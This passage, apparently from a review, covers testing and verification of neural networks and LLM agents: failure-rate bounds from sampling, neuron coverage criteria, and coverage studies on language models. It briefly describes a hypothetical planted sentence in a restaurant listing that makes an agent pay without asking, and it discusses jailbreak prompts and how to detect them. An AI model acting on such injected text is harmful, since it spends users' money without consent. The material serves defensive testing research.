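*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies and found none that model-checks agents on realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may involve hundreds of actions. The verified systems handled five to 30 actions. The review may have missed an exception, because one person selected the studies and a later search found 11 relevant papers it did not include, among them *AgentGuard*.

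Developers can also enforce rules while an agent runs, as Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) do in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. The resulting guarantee covers which actions the system permits, not the model itself.

### Estimating the failure rate from samples

Without an exhaustive check, a developer can run the agent many times and count the failures. Suppose each run independently fails with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

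(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. If n runs produce no failure, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

With n = 3,000, the limit is 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 runs. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs would be below 5%. The main advantage of sampling is that the formula does not include the number of tools or the length of the runs, so the 4 × 10⁵⁴ possible sequences do not affect the limit.

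The limit is still high for a widely used assistant. At a million tasks a day, a rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million runs without a failure. At five minutes each, the runs would take 28 years on one machine, though many machines could share the work.

Rare failures easily escape a test of 3,000 runs:

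| True failure rate | Chance that all 3,000 runs succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% |

The developer also has to recognise failures. *VitaBench*'s automatic grader agreed with human judgments on 95% of tasks in one test. If a grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 runs with no detected failures doubles from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

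The limit applies only to the distribution of tasks the developer sampled. If the developer reaches 3,000 runs by repeating the benchmark's 400 tasks, the runs limit the failure rate on those tasks, not on requests from real users. Even with real requests, a low average can hide frequent failures in a small group. If one request in 2,000 comes from someone with an unusual dietary restriction and the assistant always gets those wrong, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, well within the limit.

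Failures that someone can provoke deliberately are even harder to catch. Suppose a certain sentence in a restaurant's description causes the assistant to pay without asking. If the sentence never appears in the test tasks, three million runs will not reveal the problem, and the estimated failure rate will be correct for those tasks. Someone who discovers the sentence can put it in every listing they control, and the assistant will pay without asking each time it reads one.

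## Neuron coverage as a substitute for exhaustive checking

Random tests easily miss rare failures, so test designers also look for inputs that exercise parts of a system that random tests don't reach. For ordinary software, they measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run.

Code coverage is useless for a neural network, since almost any input executes the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that ten random inputs executed every line of code for each of its 15 networks. It proposed counting neurons (the units of earlier sections) instead of lines.

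### DeepXplore

A set of tests T covers a neuron n if at least one test x drives the neuron's output above a threshold t:

coverage(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons)

With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most 33% of the neurons in any network.

DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise this number and also expose mistakes. To avoid labelling every input by hand, it runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for disagreements. It starts from an input that all the networks label c, picks one network j, and changes the input step by step to increase

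Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to label c, and fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has covered yet. The first term keeps the other networks on the original label, the second pushes network j away from it, and the third activates the uncovered neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Further constraints keep the inputs realistic, for example by only allowing an image to be made lighter or darker.

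Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, which handled handwritten digits, photographs, steering, malicious PDFs and Android apps. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. One steering network correctly turned left on an image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share, and Pei and colleagues say it cannot guarantee that a safety property holds.

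The coverage term's benefit is less clear. In three experiments on handwritten digits, adding the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. The generated images differed more from their starting images, which Pei and colleagues considered more valuable than many similar failures with one cause. But they measured the difference pixel by pixel, so a change in brightness alone can increase it.

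### Finer criteria on four neurons

Later criteria ask for more than one activation per neuron. A small network with inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, is enough to compare them:

n₁ = max(0, a)

n₂ = max(0, b)

n₃ = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

n₄ = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

Suppose the training data span the whole input range, so each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1 in training.

**K-multisection and boundary coverage.** *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepGauge, a set of criteria by Ma and colleagues. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and computes

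(sections that some test hits) / (k × number of neurons)

Boundary coverage instead counts outputs outside the training range. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest. In the small network, no test can reach the four lower regions, because a ReLU never gives a negative output.

**Sign-sign coverage.** Developers of the most safety-critical flight software use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a door opens only when a badge is valid and an alarm is off, three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one with an invalid badge and the alarm off, and one with a valid badge and the alarm on. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sun and colleagues, adapts MC/DC to networks. In the sign-sign version, a pair of neurons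 in adjacent layers counts as covered if, between two tests, the first neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second switches as a result. The small network has four such pairs.

**Surprise coverage** compares a test's neuron outputs with those of the training data. One version calculates surprise by dividing the test's distance to the nearest training input with the same label by the distance from that training input to the nearest one with another label. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.8, the surprise is 0.25. The range of surprise values is split into bands, and coverage is the share of bands that the tests reach.

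**Neural coverage (NLC).** NLC, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it is

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

and the program adds up the layers. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means.

Three tests use the inputs (0.9, 0.7), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1). The four neurons output 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 on the first test, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 on the second, and 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.7 on the third.

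| Measure | First test | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NLC | 0 | 0.136 | 0.121 |
| Activation patterns visited | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The third test lowers NLC, although the tests have now exercised more of the network. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this disqualifies NLC as a coverage criterion, because extra tests should never reduce coverage. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' one-neuron example, if tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come before tests with outputs of 10 and −10, the rule keeps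 all four and the variance is 62.5. In the opposite order, it discards 5 and −5 and the variance is 100. In their experiments, the order changed NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell when to stop testing.

### Full coverage with few activation patterns

Suppose the small network fails whenever n₂ is on and n₄ is off. It then fails on 37.5% of the allowed inputs, but the three tests include none of these inputs, even though they achieve full neuron and two-section coverage. Sign-sign coverage is more demanding. The tests (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0.8) achieve it in full, and two of them would reveal this fault. However, the four tests cover only four of the seven possible patterns and would miss a fault that appears only when all four neurons are on.

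Full neuron coverage of a network with N neurons never requires more than N tests, because one test per neuron is enough if every neuron can be switched on. These tests cover at most N of the 2^N conceivable activation patterns, so the gap between neuron coverage and exhaustive checking grows quickly with the size of the network. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons, the tests cover at most 300 of 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

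In practice, far fewer tests are needed. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), 100 ordinary images activated 96% of the 563,210 neurons in one image classifier. Raising the activation threshold to 0.75 reduced this to 0.16%. Coverage therefore depends heavily on a threshold that has no obviously correct value.

Even testing one input for every activation pattern would not prove a network correct, because the network can behave correctly on one input and wrongly on another with the same pattern. Exact verification instead uses linear programs to check all the inputs that share a pattern.

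### Whether coverage predicts faults

Coverage could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this with 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, using eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering. To two standard attacks, one of them PGD, they added a term that rewards even activation across a layer and so tends to raise neuron coverage. They varied the weight of this term to produce test sets with different coverage.

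They compared coverage with three qualities of a test set: the share of images the network misclassified, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible labels. They calculated 64 correlations for each quality and counted a correlation as strong if it was 0.7 or higher.

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
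|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

As the weight of the coverage term rose from zero to its highest value, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some decline is unsurprising because the attacks had to optimize for two goals at once, so the experiment is better evidence against using coverage as a target than against measuring it. Harel-Canada and colleagues make a similar distinction and say they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

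In one of their examples, they altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to increase coverage by about 40%, and the network then labelled 45% of all the images as "8". Images of eights tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits do, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make images look like eights to the network. The researchers also examined test sets from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving. Many of the road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

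Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven tool. The networks' quality did not improve in line with coverage, and the tool was less effective than PGD, a gradient-based attack. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed that coverage-driven methods find fewer defects than gradient-based ones. It also found that retraining on gradient-based attacks does not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncover. The two approaches seem to find partly different defects, which is a reason to keep both.

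Sign-sign coverage is more demanding, but it did no better in a small experiment. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for one CIFAR-10 classifier. Test sets with a larger share of adversarial images, meaning images altered to fool the network, tended to have lower sign-sign coverage (correlation −0.54).

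A likely explanation is that the reasoning behind software coverage does not apply to neural networks. Inputs that follow the same path through a program often succeed or fail together, so one test can stand for many. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that adversarial inputs violate this assumption. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) notes that such inputs are spread throughout the small regions that coverage criteria define. It argues that earlier successes at finding faults probably came from searching for adversarial inputs rather than from high coverage.

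### The case for keeping coverage

One of the two main replies from defenders of coverage is that the early criteria treated all neurons alike. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) identify the neurons that matter most to a network's decisions and use them to judge how semantically diverse a test set is. This removes some irrelevant activity from the count, but the tests still check only individual inputs.

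The other reply is that coverage should measure variety, not faults. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models by comparing 5,000 different texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a much smaller selection. The coverage criteria ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. In 30 of 33, they gave a higher value to a set with two classes than to sets with one. NLC was the least reliable criterion on the first test.

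Kim and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because variety depends on the point of view. Copies that look alike to a person may produce very different activity inside a network. Kim and colleagues also separate variety from fault-finding, because a test set made up only of rare, difficult cases might reveal many faults and still have low coverage. A developer who wants to remove near-duplicates can accept these limits, since a wrong ranking does little more than leave some redundant tests in the set.

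### Coverage criteria for language models

Several criteria require too much computation or storage for large language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024; presented at the ICSE software-engineering conference in 2025) ruled out k-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage because they require a pass over the training data. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. Sign-sign coverage compares every pair of tests, and criteria that follow paths through several layers become exponentially more demanding as the paths get longer.

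Zhou and colleagues measured the remaining criteria on four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's refusals. In the attention layers, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3% over its value for the original prompts, and the jailbreak prompts raised it by an average of 15%.

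They used this difference to detect unsafe prompts and to rank tests. A small classifier given the number of active neurons in each layer distinguished ordinary from unsafe prompts with an average accuracy of 93.6% on three models. To rank tests, they set a threshold on how much coverage each new prompt added, which separated the unsafe prompts from the paraphrases with 84–91% accuracy, depending on the model. In a small trial, choosing prompts by coverage also exposed more unsafe replies than choosing at random.

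However, coverage also rose on unsafe prompts in models without safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the prompts' unusual templates and instructions may be part of the reason. The rise may therefore reflect strange wording, in which case coverage could increase little for an unsafe request in everyday language and a lot for a harmless but oddly written one.

The study by Ren and colleagues, from October 2026, includes a control for a similar problem. They altered texts slightly, for example by introducing typos, and separated the alterations that changed a model's answer from those that did not. Adding texts that fooled Llama-2 raised boundary coverage from 0.45 to as much as 0.68. This is not strong evidence that the criterion responds to errors, because alterations that left the answer unchanged raised coverage almost as much as those that changed it (0.216 versus 0.221,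 averaged over the decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama-2).

Across all the criteria and model types, harmful alterations added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but far too weakly to be useful for finding them. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests raised the number that fooled a model by only a few per cent. (The paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%.)

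### Coverage in a safety argument

Coverage is most informative when it is low. If a neuron stayed off in every test, the developer has no evidence about how the network behaves when that neuron is on, and can look for inputs that activate it. High coverage rules out only this gap. In a safety argument, a developer can use coverage to justify adding tests or removing near-duplicates, and perhaps to flag unusual inputs for review while the system runs.

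Coverage also plays a smaller part in aviation than the comparison with MC/DC suggests. Engineers there derive tests from written requirements and use coverage to find code that those tests missed. They can read that code and decide whether it needs another test, lacks a requirement or should be deleted. When no test activates a neuron, engineers can seldom tell what the neuron is for, and the network often has no complete requirements to check it against.

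A coverage figure also can't be converted into a failure rate, because the 3/n limit holds only for randomly drawn tests, and tests chosen for their coverage are deliberately unrepresentative. A developer who wants to measure coverage and also bound the failure rate has to keep a separate random sample.
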